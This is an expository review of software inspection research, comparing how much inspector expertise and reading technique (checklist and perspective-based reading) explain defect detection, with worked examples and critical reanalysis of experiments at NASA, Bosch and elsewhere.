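# Inspector expertise and reading technique in finding defects

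## How software inspection works and what is in dispute

In a software inspection, people look for defects in a document or program by reading it in a planned way, without running it. A defect is a fault that would need correcting, such as a missing rule in a specification or a wrong comparison in a line of code. Fagan set out the first formal version at IBM in 1976, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. The argument for it was mostly about money. Fagan estimated that correcting a defect in the last half of development costs 10 to 100 times as much as correcting it early.

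Some inspectors find several times as many defects as others in the same document. Some researchers think the inspector's expertise matters most, others put more weight on the instructions for reading, and a third group thinks the right instructions depend on who is reading.

The same disagreement applies to checking long AI work, meaning reports, programs, proofs or records of many-step tasks that an AI system has produced and that are too long to judge at a glance. Someone with a fixed budget for checking such work has to decide whether to spend it on better people or better instructions.

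### From preparation to repair

Fagan's inspection takes about four people: a moderator who runs it, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. After an overview, each of them studies the material alone in order to understand it, a stage Fagan calls preparation. People notice some flagrant defects while preparing, but Fagan expected most to turn up when the team meets, for no more than two hours at a time. At the meeting one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the design piece by piece, covering every branch of its logic. The others speak up when something looks wrong. The moderator notes the type and severity of each defect and keeps the team from hunting for solutions. Afterwards the author makes the repairs and the moderator checks them. If the repairs touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

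Many organisations now inspect software in three steps, which *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) lists as preparation, collection and repair. In this version, preparation means that each inspector reads alone to find defects. The inspectors then meet, largely to pool their findings and discard the mistaken ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the meeting adds. Lawrence Votta studied design inspections in industry and found that only about 5% of the defects were first discovered at the meeting. In the code inspections that Porter and colleagues followed at the telecommunications company Lucent, the figure was 30%. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment with 21 graduate students that tested the meeting's value directly. Some teams read alone and then met, while others replaced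 the meeting with a second round of reading alone. The teams that did not meet found more defects in total. The experiment was small, and the researchers wanted it replicated before relying on the result.

Even on the higher figure, though, reviewers find about 70% of the defects while reading the document alone. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, therefore treat defect detection as individual work. Lahtinen (2012), in *Application of the perspective-based reading technique in the nuclear I&C context*, a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, also concludes that individual preparation contributes most to an inspection's success. So the dispute is mainly about what happens during this individual reading.

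### Three ways to read one requirement

A reading technique is a set of instructions on how to read and what to look for during an inspection. The three that matter most here are easiest to compare on an example. Here is an invented requirement for the keypad on an office door:

> After three wrong codes, the keypad shall lock for ten minutes.

The defect is that the sentence omits when the count of wrong codes resets to zero. If it never resets, an employee who mistypes the code once a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday will be locked out for ten minutes on Wednesday, even though she typed the right code straight after each earlier mistake.

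In **ad hoc reading**, inspectors have no prescribed technique and rely on their own intuition and experience. An inspector who once maintained a login system will probably ask about the reset at once, while someone else sees a clear sentence with a number and a duration in it and moves on.

**Checklist-based reading** gives the inspector a list of questions or fault types to check. Suppose two questions on the list apply to the keypad: whether the requirement says what happens after a wrong input, and whether every duration has a unit. The answer to both is yes, so neither question exposes the defect. A question about counters would work better, such as this one from Fagan's sample checklist for designs: "Are All Increment Counts Properly Initialized (0 or 1)?" To answer it, the inspector has to think about the counter. But the question concerns the counter's starting value, so the inspector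 must still work out unaided that the reset is missing.

Laitenberger and colleagues see this as a general weakness. People build checklists from past defects, so inspectors who follow them tend to overlook kinds of defect that nobody has recorded. The questions rarely come with instructions on how to answer them, and the inspector leaves no written analysis that a colleague could repeat. Every inspector also has to check everything, including a lot of irrelevant detail when the document is long.

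**Perspective-based reading** asks the inspector to read as someone who will use the document and to build what that person would need from it. Basili, Green and colleagues tried a version on NASA developers in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. In their version, an inspector reading as a tester designs tests, one reading as a developer drafts a high-level design, and one reading as a user writes a manual. The tester writes tests for each requirement while answering five questions, including whether the requirement supplies all the information needed to set the test criteria and whether the programmer might interpret the requirement differently.

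The tester's first test for the keypad is to enter three wrong codes and expect a lock. The next might be to enter two wrong codes, a right one, then another wrong one. The tester cannot fill in the expected result for this second test because the requirement does not specify whether a right code clears the count of wrong ones. The developer finds the same defect when deciding what clears the stored count. The inspector writing the manual may well just reword the requirement in friendlier language and miss the defect.

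That failure is a price the technique accepts. Laitenberger and colleagues assume that a perspective gives an inspector a high chance of finding some defects and a low chance of finding the rest, so they do not necessarily expect one perspective-based inspector to beat one checklist inspector. They expect the gain to appear in teams, and even there it is not automatic. Suppose two checklist inspectors each have a 50% chance of finding any given defect, independently of one another. Together they find

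$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$$

of the defects. Now take two inspectors with different perspectives, each with an 80% chance on the defects that suit their own perspective and 46% on the others. Both miss a given defect with probability 0.2 × 0.54, or about 11%, so the pair finds 89%. If the chances are only 60% and 10%, the pair finds 64% and does worse than the checklist pair. Dividing up the attention pays only when each inspector gains enough on the targeted defects to make up for what they lose elsewhere.

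### Counting what an inspector finds

At any point in a document there either is a defect or there is not, and the inspector either reports one or does not. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Inspector reports a defect | Inspector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a defect** | Hit | Miss |
| **There is no defect** | False positive | Correct rejection |

Reporting the keypad's missing reset rule is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Complaining that "ten minutes" is vague is a false positive, and leaving a sound requirement alone is a correct rejection.

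Detection effectiveness is the share of the known defects that an inspector finds. An inspector who finds 7 of 20 known defects scores 35%. The measure does not count false positives, so an inspector who objected to every sentence would score 100% without helping the team. False positives are a real problem in practice. Of the issues that teams recorded at the Lucent meetings, Porter and colleagues classed 22% as false positives, 60% as matters of readability or coding style, and only 18% as true defects.

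The other difficulty is that nobody knows how many defects a real program contains. Researchers can try to estimate the total from the overlap between inspectors' findings, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many tagged fish they catch again. Porter and colleagues considered this method but abandoned it, partly because their inspectors often found completely different sets of defects. Experimenters therefore often put defects into a document on purpose so that they can score detection. Basili and colleagues, for instance, used a 17-page specification for a cash machine with 29 of these seeded defects. Seeding makes the task somewhat less realistic, since a planted defect may be easier or harder to spot than one an author made by accident.

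### Technique, structure and expertise

Reading technique is easy to confuse with process structure and task expertise. Process structure is the team size, number of sessions and order of steps in an inspection. Task expertise is skill at this particular detection task, which is not the same as years of experience.

Success stories about inspection tend to mix the effects of structure, technique and skill. Fagan reports that inspections at the insurer Aetna caught 82% of all the defects found in a program by the end of its first six months of use. But Fagan's method combines structure, in the form of assigned roles and a team meeting, with technique, in the form of checklists and lists of recent defect types to study. The result also depended on the skill of the three to five participants, so the 82% cannot be divided among the three factors after the fact.

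To separate the effects of structure, inspectors and reading technique, researchers have to vary one and control the others. Porter and colleagues varied structure in 88 inspections of a commercial product over 18 months. They randomly assigned teams of one, two or four inspectors to one session or two, and in some two-session inspections the author had to repair the known defects between sessions. They also drew the inspectors at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, none of whom had a checklist. The researchers dropped single-session inspections by one person during the study because they found them ineffective. Otherwise, structure made no significant difference to how well teams detected defects, although some arrangements took far longer. Results like this are part of why some researchers looked to the inspectors themselves for an explanation.

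How inspections are organised can still matter if enough teams are used. Porter and colleagues' 1995 review describes an experiment in which nine teams of three students inspected the same requirements document, seeded with 99 defects. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine together found 78%. The nine inspections took 324 person-hours in total, so the result is perhaps better evidence for more reading than for cleverer organisation.

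To compare reading techniques, Laitenberger and colleagues had 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom use both a checklist and perspective-based reading, with two inspectors in every inspection. Each developer served as their own comparison, which was sensible because earlier studies had found that performance differed by a factor of 4 to 25 among experienced developers with equivalent backgrounds.

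### The spread to be explained

*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) covers 68 papers on testing, inspection and automated analysis. The effectiveness of inspection varies widely in the survey, from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of about 34% and a median of 30%. Wagner infers that effectiveness must depend on other factors, and names staff experience as a likely one based on a rule of thumb about software testers.

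This range is across published results, not across inspectors reading the same document, so part of it must come from differences in the documents, the time allowed and how researchers counted the total. Wagner also weighted every data set equally, whether it was a single experiment or an average over many, because the sample sizes were often unknown.

To say how much of a spread comes from people and how much from technique, researchers use the share of variance: the fraction of the spread in results that a factor accounts for in a statistical model. Here are invented scores for four inspectors who each try two techniques on comparable documents:

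| Inspector | Checklist-based | Perspective-based | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Chloe | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| David | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The overall average is 45%. The squared distances of the eight scores from that average add up to 2,200, which measures their total spread. If only technique mattered, every score would equal its column's average of 40 or 50 and the sum would be 200, so technique accounts for 9% of the spread. If each inspector instead scored their own average both times, the sum would be 2,000, so differences between inspectors account for the other 91%. Real data also leave a remainder for chance, differences between documents, and techniques that help some inspectors and hinder others.

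Technique matters even though it accounts for only 9% of the variance. Perspective-based reading adds ten points for everyone in the table, which means Ana finds 50% more defects. The share also depends on who is in the group. Without Chloe and David, technique accounts for 50% of the remaining variance, although it still adds the same ten points. A manager deciding how to spend money would want to know both the gain from the technique and the gain from changing the inspector. Replacing Ana with David adds forty points, but to get that gain the manager must be able to tell in advance which candidate is the better inspector.

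## The view that the inspector's expertise matters most

Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, identify individuals' task expertise as the primary driver of how well a review performs. Their term "technical review" includes inspection. They applied the behavioural theory of group performance, a psychological theory about small groups, to software. The credibility of their claim therefore depends on what the psychologists found and on how closely inspection teams resemble the groups those psychologists studied.

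### Survival on the moon

Bottger (1981) laid the groundwork two decades earlier in *Group composition and performance*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Sauer's co-author Philip Yetton. He reported four studies with 400 people, who worked alone, in 70 groups, or both. Psychologists at the time mostly explained a team's results by how its members interacted. Bottger pointed out that few studies had found any benefit from training people in group dynamics, and set out to measure how much a team's results depend on its members' ability at the task.

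All four studies used the NASA moon exercise. Participants imagine that they have crash-landed on the moon, about 200 miles from their mother ship, with 15 items intact. They rank the items by how much each would help them reach the ship. NASA's experts supplied the reference ranking, which puts oxygen first and matches last, since matches won't burn without air. The score is the total number of places by which the items differ from their NASA ranks, so zero is perfect. Participants usually rank the items alone before the group agrees on a joint ranking, which lets researchers compare what the members knew with how the group used that knowledge.

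What the group makes of it depends on its decision scheme, the rule (usually unspoken) by which a group turns its members' separate answers into one. Take the magnetic compass, which NASA ranks 14th because the moon has no global magnetic field. Suppose two members of a group rank it third and fourth, and another member, who knows about the magnetic field, ranks it 14th. A group that gives everyone equal weight ends up at seventh, which is seven places off. If the knowledgeable member counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the result is

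$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 14 = 11.9$$

or about 12th, only two places off.

Bottger found that team performance had two components, which correspond to the opinions and the weights in this example. The first depended on the members' average ability, and the second on how closely the group came to a rational, unequal weighting of their opinions. Achieving that weighting required members to take part in the discussion in proportion to their expertise. Influence depended mainly on expertise, though participants mostly believed that whoever talked most had the most influence.

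More members helped, though at a falling rate. In both real and simulated groups, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of group size:

$$\text{performance} = a + b \log_2(\text{size})$$

Here *b* is the gain from doubling the group. Going from two members to four helps as much as going from four to eight, so each of the last four members adds, on average, half as much as each of the two added before them. The gain from doubling was larger for groups with more capable members and for groups with more rational decision strategies. A manager therefore gets more out of enlarging a group whose members are already good at the task.

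Bottger and Yetton (1987), in *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, then tried to improve groups by training their members to make better use of their knowledge of the task. They worked with 169 managers and 207 MBA students in 80 groups, again on the moon exercise. The training raised both the groups' resources, meaning what the members brought with them, and the groups' performance by 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain lifts an average group to about the 73rd percentile of untrained groups.

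The matching gains are consistent with the groups improving because their members did. They don't prove it, because Bottger's thesis had found that training individuals also improved how their groups worked together and combined opinions. The result also didn't make training in group process look useless, since the groups' advantage over their average member was similar to what earlier researchers had achieved by changing a group's process or structure. Bottger and Yetton concluded that training individuals complements the usual approach, at least in the laboratory.

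### From the moon to a software review

Sauer and colleagues used the theory both to explain review results and to propose ways of improving them, and they presented the outcome as a programme for future research. Its main propositions, as they and later researchers state them, are:

- Individuals' task expertise is the primary driver of review performance.
- Expertise matters when inspectors read alone and again when they meet. Chowdhury and Land (2004), in *The impact of training-by-examples on inspection performance using two laboratory experiments*, restate this and add that reviewers who lack expertise are uncertain at the meeting, which weakens the inspection.
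- Task training can improve an individual's performance. This is how Wong and Wilson, in *Does Task Training Really Affect Group Performance?*, summarise the claim before testing it.
- Two reviewers perform as well as a larger group. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, cite the 2000 paper for this along with two others.

On this view, individual expertise matters most because inspectors find most defects while reading alone, so a meeting mostly works with the issues they bring to it. Expertise also matters in the meeting itself, where inspectors decide which of those issues are real, because judging a colleague's finding probably takes much the same skill as making one. Process structure, a rival explanation, had also explained less than hoped, and Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software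 Inspections*, still had a lot of variation to account for.

A skilled inspector may not need to dominate the meeting. Volmer and Sonnentag (2011), in *The role of star performers in software design teams*, review laboratory research showing that when a member can demonstrate that an answer is right, the group gets the answer if just one member has it. Many defects can be demonstrated this way. Once somebody asks when the keypad's count of wrong codes resets, everyone else can look at the requirement and see that the rule is missing. Experts have a harder time when there is no such quick check, because groups tend to discount an expert whose view is too far from everyone else's.

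The moon exercise is only partly comparable to an inspection. A group ranking items has to agree on one answer, so a confident member who is wrong can make the result worse, whereas an inspection team can keep every true defect that anybody finds. Two mediocre inspectors who each independently find 40% of the defects find 64% between them, slightly more than a good inspector who finds 60% alone. Bottger's results on weighting opinions therefore apply mainly to how a team decides what counts as a defect, and much less to the search itself. The moon exercise also tests general knowledge and reasoning on a problem that none of the participants had faced in real life, whereas professional inspectors have often read code for years.

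Sauer and colleagues stress the importance of understanding what makes up expertise in reading software. One way to break it down is the model of performance that Wong and Wilson take from the psychologist John Campbell, who distinguishes knowledge of the task, skill in carrying it out, and motivation. For the keypad, the knowledge might be that every counter needs a rule for resetting it. The skill is to look for that rule whenever a counter appears, even on page 16 of a dull specification, and motivation determines whether the inspector is still reading properly by then.

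*Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections* (Cooper, 2010) describes two experiments that also offer some evidence on how skilled readers work. In one, experienced programmers remembered a program's "beacons" more reliably than the rest of it, while novices did not. A beacon is a piece of code that signals a familiar pattern, such as a swap of two neighbouring values inside a loop, which suggests that the program is sorting a list. In the other experiment, inspectors who switched rapidly between related design diagrams found more defects than those who concentrated on one diagram at a time.

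Cooper thinks expertise has many dimensions, so an inspector may be an expert on one kind of problem and a novice on another. Someone who is excellent at following a single function may be poor at spotting a fault spread across four files. If Cooper is right, the advice to use the best inspector is incomplete, because the best inspector for one document may not be the best for the next.

Sauer and colleagues conclude that organisations need to reconsider how they manage reviews, and that focusing on expertise gives them specific ways to improve. Together with the propositions on training and team size, this implies spending less on large meetings and more on finding and training a few good readers.

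Open-source projects independently arrived at a similar practice. Rigby and colleagues studied six of them, including Linux and the Apache web server, and found that experts review small changes in the areas they know, without having to work at the same time. Developers choose what to review. An earlier study of Linux that they cite found that an average of 2.35 reviewers responded to each change.

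This is encouraging for the theory, but Rigby and colleagues chose only successful projects, so they could not check whether failed ones had reviewed their code in the same way. The projects kept no record of how many defects reviewers found, so the researchers counted the issues that reviewers discussed, including questions and false alarms. They measured expertise by how long people had been with the project and how much work they had done on it, which is closer to experience than to skill at finding defects.

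### Tests of training

Lesley Land, another of the four authors, went on to test the claim about training in several experiments. Chowdhury and Land first ran two laboratory experiments on training inspectors with examples of defects, and the results conflicted. They took this as an indirect sign that an effective inspection process matters too.

Land, Tan and Bin (2005), in *Investigating training effects on software reviews*, followed this up with 86 participants in four conditions. One group had no training, one learned only the inspection process, and the other two learned the process and then either practised it or studied worked examples. Practice and worked examples both looked very promising, though it was less clear which was better. Neither had any effect on false positives. So the training seems to have helped people notice defects without making them any better at recognising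 a mistaken report, which is the skill inspectors need in a meeting.

Wong and Wilson found no benefit from training, but their experiment was not well suited to finding one. They gave 192 information systems students a design document to inspect, alone for an hour and then in groups of four for another hour. They relied on whatever training in software review the students already had, formal or informal, rather than assigning anyone to training. Only about 18% had any, and the average was 2.5 hours. The students had also just spent six weeks learning the software package used in the course, which Wong and Wilson believe is the main reason earlier review training made no difference.

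The statistics are also a reason for caution. Wong and Wilson report a correlation of 0.21 between training and the number of true defects a student found, and call it not significant. But with 192 students, any correlation above about 0.14 is significant at the usual 5% level, so they may have calculated it from only the students who had some training, about three dozen.

The group results are odder still. More training went with fewer net defects, meaning true defects minus false positives and incomplete reports. That correlation was −0.46, and Wong and Wilson mark it as significant at the 1% level. They also report a correlation of 0.50 between training and false positives, which they mark as not significant. If both figures come from the same 48 groups, at least one of them must be wrong. It seems best to give this experiment very little weight in either direction. (For experience, as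 opposed to training, Wong and Wilson (2003), in *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance*, found a weak positive correlation with the defects that the same students found.)

Teaching people to inspect often means teaching them a way of reading, as supporters of reading techniques recommend, so even a clear benefit from training would not settle whether expertise matters more than technique. Wong and Wilson suggest that training in perspective-based reading might have helped their students. If it had, one could credit the improvement to the students' greater expertise or to the technique.

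### What the theory left out

The theory's own developers, Land, Wong and Jeffery, revised it in *An extension of the behavioral theory of group performance in software development* (2003) because the original did not consider how the inspection process or the document under inspection might influence results. Their extended model includes the software product's quality attributes and the step-by-step review processes that researchers had developed by then. It also describes the inspectors in more detail, covering their technical and nontechnical characteristics.

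If the original theory left out the inspection process, then calling expertise the primary driver only ranks it above the other factors in the theory, such as how a group combines its members' opinions. It does not show that a good inspector matters more than a good checklist. The extended model can include both expertise and reading technique, and its developers discuss how the factors interact, but data are still needed to tell which is stronger.

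Land also worked on the group side of the theory. *Software Group Reviews and the Impact of Procedural Roles on Defect Detection* (Land, 2002) summarises a doctoral thesis on whether reviews need meetings and whether it helps to give people roles in them. If most of the searching happens beforehand, a meeting should be more useful for judging reports than for finding new defects. The experiment in *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) had roughly this result. It compared teams that met with nominal teams, which are the pooled findings of people who never meet. The real teams detected few new defects at their meetings and were less effective than the nominal ones, but they reported fewer false positives. This is consistent with the idea that expertise also helps teams judge reports at the meeting, but confirming it would require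 showing that expert teams filter out false positives better than inexpert teams do.

Tests of this sort were rare in software research generally. *A Systematic Review of Theory Use in Software Engineering Experiments* (Hannay, Sjøberg and Dybå, 2007) covered 103 articles that reported experiments between 1993 and 2002. Only 24 used a theory to explain the effect they were studying, and few tested or modified one. The review mentions an experiment that cited the behavioural theory of group performance when discussing whether its participants were representative. That experiment assumed the dominance of task expertise without testing it.

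### The best member and the average

If expertise drives results, a manager still has to decide whether to look for one outstanding person or several competent ones. Volmer and Sonnentag studied this question with 29 software development teams in German software companies. A year later, they had usable data on 20 teams, with 96 engineers in total. At the start, supervisors rated each engineer on six aspects of performance, including technical knowledge and problem solving. After 12 months, executives rated each team on measures such as technical quality, cost and keeping to schedule.

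The researchers then tested whether the score of a team's best member predicted the later rating when they controlled for the other members' average score, the team's earlier performance, how often it met, the share of men in it and several other factors. Adding the best member's score to the model raised the share of variance it explained in later team performance from 61% to 79%. The other members' average score then had almost no separate effect, and the second-best member's score added nothing significant.

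This supports hiring a star less strongly than the two figures suggest, because a model with nine predictors will fit data from only 20 teams quite well by chance alone. The standard correction for this lowers the figures to about 33% and 60%. The gain from including the best member remains, but its size is uncertain. Teams with a strong best member also tended to have strong members in general (the two scores correlated at 0.79), which makes their effects hard to separate. Taken singly, the best member's score correlated at 0.70 with later performance and the average of the others at 0.60, a small difference for 20 teams.

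Besides technical skill, it also mattered how often engineers questioned assumptions and encouraged others to see problems from different perspectives, as rated by their co-workers. The highest-rated member's score on this measure explained a further 12% of the variance in a model that already included the best technical member. These were never the same person, so a manager who hired only for technical skill would have missed the second kind of contributor.

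The study bears only indirectly on inspection, since supervisors rated general job performance and nobody counted defects. To test whether expertise is the primary driver, researchers would have to score inspectors on one document, assign them different reading techniques for a second, and see whether the earlier scores or the techniques better predict what they find. Land's experiments varied training and studied meetings and roles instead, so this question remained on the research agenda that Sauer and colleagues had set.

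## The view that reading technique matters most

Researchers who put reading technique first agree with Sauer and colleagues that individual reading decides how an inspection turns out, but they disagree about how to improve it. Basili and colleagues point out that programming courses spend almost all their effort on writing code and almost none on reading it, so an organisation that relies on skilled readers may not have many. *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) calls reading "a fundamental technology" for achieving quality software. If reading is a technology, an organisation can develop it, test it and teach it to everybody.

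Laitenberger, Atkison and El Emam (2000) state this view most clearly in *Using Inspection Technology in Object-oriented Development Projects*. They write that many inspection methods assume inspectors already have the reading skills they need, although education and training seldom develop those skills. They argue that good technical support can compensate. On this view, skill matters, but a technique can substitute for it, and improving the technique is the more practical way to improve inspections.

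### The case for prescribing a technique

Part of the argument is that a reading technique can be taught to everyone, while a department may have only two or three excellent inspectors, who are probably also the people it most needs for other work. Bosch Telecom taught 60 developers two reading techniques, and how to run an inspection meeting, in courses of two and a half days each.

A written technique also makes the work repeatable. When an excellent inspector finds a defect by intuition, nobody else learns how to find the next one, and the skill is lost when the inspector leaves. If a written procedure misses a defect, someone can change the procedure. Basili and colleagues therefore want a technique to be detailed enough for others to repeat, fitted to a particular kind of document, and adjustable when the project changes. Experiments can test for repeatability, since inspectors who follow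 the same detailed procedure should differ less from one another than inspectors who use their own methods.

The last part of the argument is that three people who read in the same way tend to notice the same things, so giving each member of a team a different technique should widen what the team covers.

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published some earlier evidence for this view in 1995. They tested a related technique called defect-based reading, in which each inspector looks for one class of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. According to a summary by Basili and colleagues, these inspectors did about 35% better than those who used a checklist or no technique, and were no worse at finding defects outside their assigned class. Inspectors with a checklist did no better than those with no technique, so a list of things to look for does not seem to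 be enough to produce the benefit.

### How a technique is supposed to work on the reader

Laitenberger and colleagues wrote instructions for Bosch that take inspectors through the code step by step. An inspector reading as a "code analyst" lists the functions in the program and draws a diagram of which function calls which. Starting with the functions that call no others, the analyst works out what each group of assignments does, combines the groups into larger pieces, and continues until there is a written description of the whole function. The analyst compares this description with the specification only once it is complete. An inspector reading as a tester draws the same diagram, chooses test cases that reach every branch and loop, and works through the code by hand to determine the output.

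Suppose a library's specification says that a book 30 or more days late incurs a fine, and the code checks whether the number of days is greater than 30. One item on a checklist might be whether all comparisons are correct. An inspector can easily glance at the line, see a sensible-looking comparison with the right number, and answer yes. The analyst has to write down "fines the borrower when the book is more than 30 days late", which plainly differs from the specification. The tester will probably try a book that is exactly 30 days late and see that no fine appears.

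In both cases the inspector has to produce something that requires understanding the code. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that this active work exposes subtler defects than scanning does, and that the instructions help by breaking a large document into pieces small enough to understand. The written descriptions and test cases also give an organiser much stronger evidence that the inspector did the work than ticks on a checklist would.

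The technique also narrows what each inspector looks for. Many researchers assumed that this helps because it reduces overlap, meaning defects that two inspectors both find. Laitenberger and colleagues show that this explanation is wrong. Let *P* be a checklist inspector's chance of finding a given defect, and *H* and *L* a perspective-based inspector's chances on targeted and other defects. Two inspectors whose perspectives divide the defects between them both find a given defect with probability *HL*. If better instructions raise *H*, the overlap goes up, and so does the total number of defects found. The pair of specialists beats the pair with checklists whenever

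$$(1-H)(1-L) < (1-P)^2$$

which just says that the specialists are less likely to both miss a defect. The condition can also be written as

$$H-P > (P-L)\,\frac{1-P}{1-L}$$

The fraction on the right is less than one, so each inspector's gain on targeted defects can be smaller than the loss on the others. If *P* is 50% and *L* is 30%, for instance, the inspector loses 20 points on untargeted defects but needs to gain only a little over 14 on targeted ones. Low overlap is therefore a poor sign of whether the technique is working. That depends on how much better the instructions make people at finding the targeted defects, which only an experiment can measure.

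### The first trials at NASA

Basili and colleagues ran their experiment with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995. On a Monday, each developer read two requirements documents using the usual NASA technique, which relied on a list of concerns the organisation had built up over time. On the Wednesday, they learned one perspective (designer, tester or user) and used it on two new documents. Each day, one document described NASA flight software and the other described a generic system, either a cash machine or a parking garage. The graders did not know which technique each developer had used.

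The table gives the average share of seeded defects that individuals found. The last column shows how much inspectors differed, measured as the standard deviation of their personal averages across the two techniques and calculated from the published analysis of variance.

| Run and documents | Usual technique | Perspective-based | Difference | Spread between inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 20.6% | 24.9% | +4.3 points | 7.6 points |
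| 1994, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | −0.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 1995, generic | 24.6% | 32.1% | +7.5 points | 11.2 points |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | +4.0 points | 25.1 points |

Only the 7.5-point gain was statistically significant. Basili and colleagues report that technique accounted for 44% of the variance in that comparison, but this is a share of the variation within each inspector's pair of scores, which excludes differences between inspectors. Technique accounted for 8% of the total variation and differences between inspectors for 81%, though the 81% includes some chance variation. In the other three comparisons, technique accounted for less than 6%.

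The gain on the generic documents in 1995 was fairly consistent, though. If individual changes follow a bell curve, a gain that large and consistent means about seven in eight inspectors improved.

It is less certain that the technique caused the improvement. Everyone used perspective-based reading second, after practising on two documents, and no control group read all four documents in the usual way. Inspectors also read the NASA document first on the Monday and the generic one first on the Wednesday, and they were fresher for whichever came first. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that this order would inflate the gain on generic documents and shrink it on NASA ones. If the true gain was the same for both kinds, averaging them cancels the effect of order and leaves a gain of about 6 points in 1995 and 2 in the pilot. Both figures still include any benefit from practice.

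A 2015 post on the blog *The Shape of Code* reanalysed the data from Basili and colleagues using a regression that allows for repeated scores from the same person. The kind of document and the order in which documents were read that day both predicted the share of defects found, but reading technique made no noticeable difference. The blogger suggested that the inspectors may not have had enough time to change their habits. This fits with comments from some of the more experienced inspectors, one of whom told Basili and colleagues, "I reverted to what I normally do."

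Basili and colleagues were more interested in teams than individuals, so they simulated teams of three by pooling the defects that separate inspectors had found. Each perspective-based team had one inspector from each perspective. In 1995, these teams found 62% of the defects in the generic documents, compared with 48% for teams using the usual technique. In the NASA documents, they found 85%, compared with 79%. Both differences were significant.

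Most of this improvement probably did not come from dividing up the work. Three independent inspectors who each find 24.6% of the defects find 57% together, and three who each find 32.1% find 69%. The individual gain on the generic documents would therefore account for about 12 of the 14 points that the simulated teams gained. The same calculation for the other three comparisons leaves one to three points that different perspectives might explain. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin similarly concluded from a later experiment, in *Are the perspectives really different?*, that combining several perspectives may not cover more defects than using one.

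### Comparisons with a checklist

The NASA trials compared perspective-based reading with whatever people already did. Laitenberger and colleagues compared it with a checklist at Bosch. They ran the experiment three times in 1998 with 20 developers each time, and half the developers used the checklist first to control for order. The developers inspected real modules written in C that were 375 to 915 lines long and contained 8 to 16 defects. The checklist had 27 questions, such as whether the code uses any variable before giving it a value. In the perspective-based inspections, one member of each pair read as a code analyst and the other as a tester.

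Pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading in all three runs. The published effect sizes and standard deviations imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, which are substantial given that average scores ranged from 58% to 78%. Inspectors took longer over their own reading in two of the runs, up to 26% longer in the first, but the whole inspection took less time per defect because they found more defects and explained them faster in the meeting. When asked which technique was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 inspectors chose the checklist and 11 chose perspective-based reading.

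Laitenberger and colleagues pooled the runs and report an average effect size (a difference divided by a standard deviation) of 1.08. Anything above about 0.8 usually counts as large. However, they adjusted the standard deviation to leave out stable differences between pairs. This is a reasonable way to judge how reliably a technique works, but it makes the effect look bigger relative to the differences between people. Without the adjustment, the average is about 0.7. They also report a combined p-value of 0.000016, but the method they describe gives about 0.001, which is still good evidence that the difference in these runs was not due to chance.

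They reported how much pairs of inspectors varied within each technique, but not how much individual inspectors did. The standard deviation between pairs was 14 to 21 points, so the technique's gain was about as large as the standard deviation in one run and smaller in the other two.

Scores also varied less among pairs using perspective-based reading. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive technique removes some of the effects of "human factors", which would confirm the prediction about repeatability. The smaller variation is weak evidence for this, however, because each module had so few defects. If a pair has a 70% chance of finding each defect, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points with 8 defects and 11 with 16. Most of the spread in these scores could be luck, and the experiment had only nine or ten pairs per run.

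In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (1999), Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison on design diagrams with 18 practitioners in six teams of three. Most of the practitioners had only a few years of programming experience. Teams found 58% of the defects with perspective-based reading, at 56 minutes per defect, and 43% with the checklist, at 132 minutes per defect.

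According to a footnote in that paper, the published results leave out two participants who performed very differently from everyone else, which the researchers put down to lack of experience. Including them did not change the conclusions, so leaving them out does not undermine the finding about technique. But the paper also does not report the spread among the remaining inspectors, so the published figures do not show how much individuals differed. Each team in this experiment, as at Bosch, also served as its own comparison. This design cancels out differences between people, which makes the effect of a technique easier to detect but means that the headline results cannot show whether technique or those differences matter more.

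### Experiments in which the technique did not help

In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the same two techniques on design diagrams with 59 third-year students at Osaka University. Each student used only one technique. The average score was 69.1% with perspective-based reading and 70.2% with the checklist. When the researchers simulated teams of three, the checklist teams won at least 98% of the comparisons.

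The near-tie between individuals is misleading because perspective-based readers looked only at the diagrams relevant to their perspective, and their scores appear to be shares of the defects in those diagrams. Their average time and time per defect imply that they found about five defects each, while checklist readers found about ten of the 15. Dividing up the diagrams also explains much of the difference between teams. In a checklist team, all three readers had a chance to find every defect. In a perspective-based team, only the "user" read the activity diagrams and only the "implementer" read the component diagrams, so seven defects could each be found by only one person. The experiment is reasonable evidence against dividing up a document too strictly, but weaker evidence on whether building tests or designs helps people read the parts they are given.

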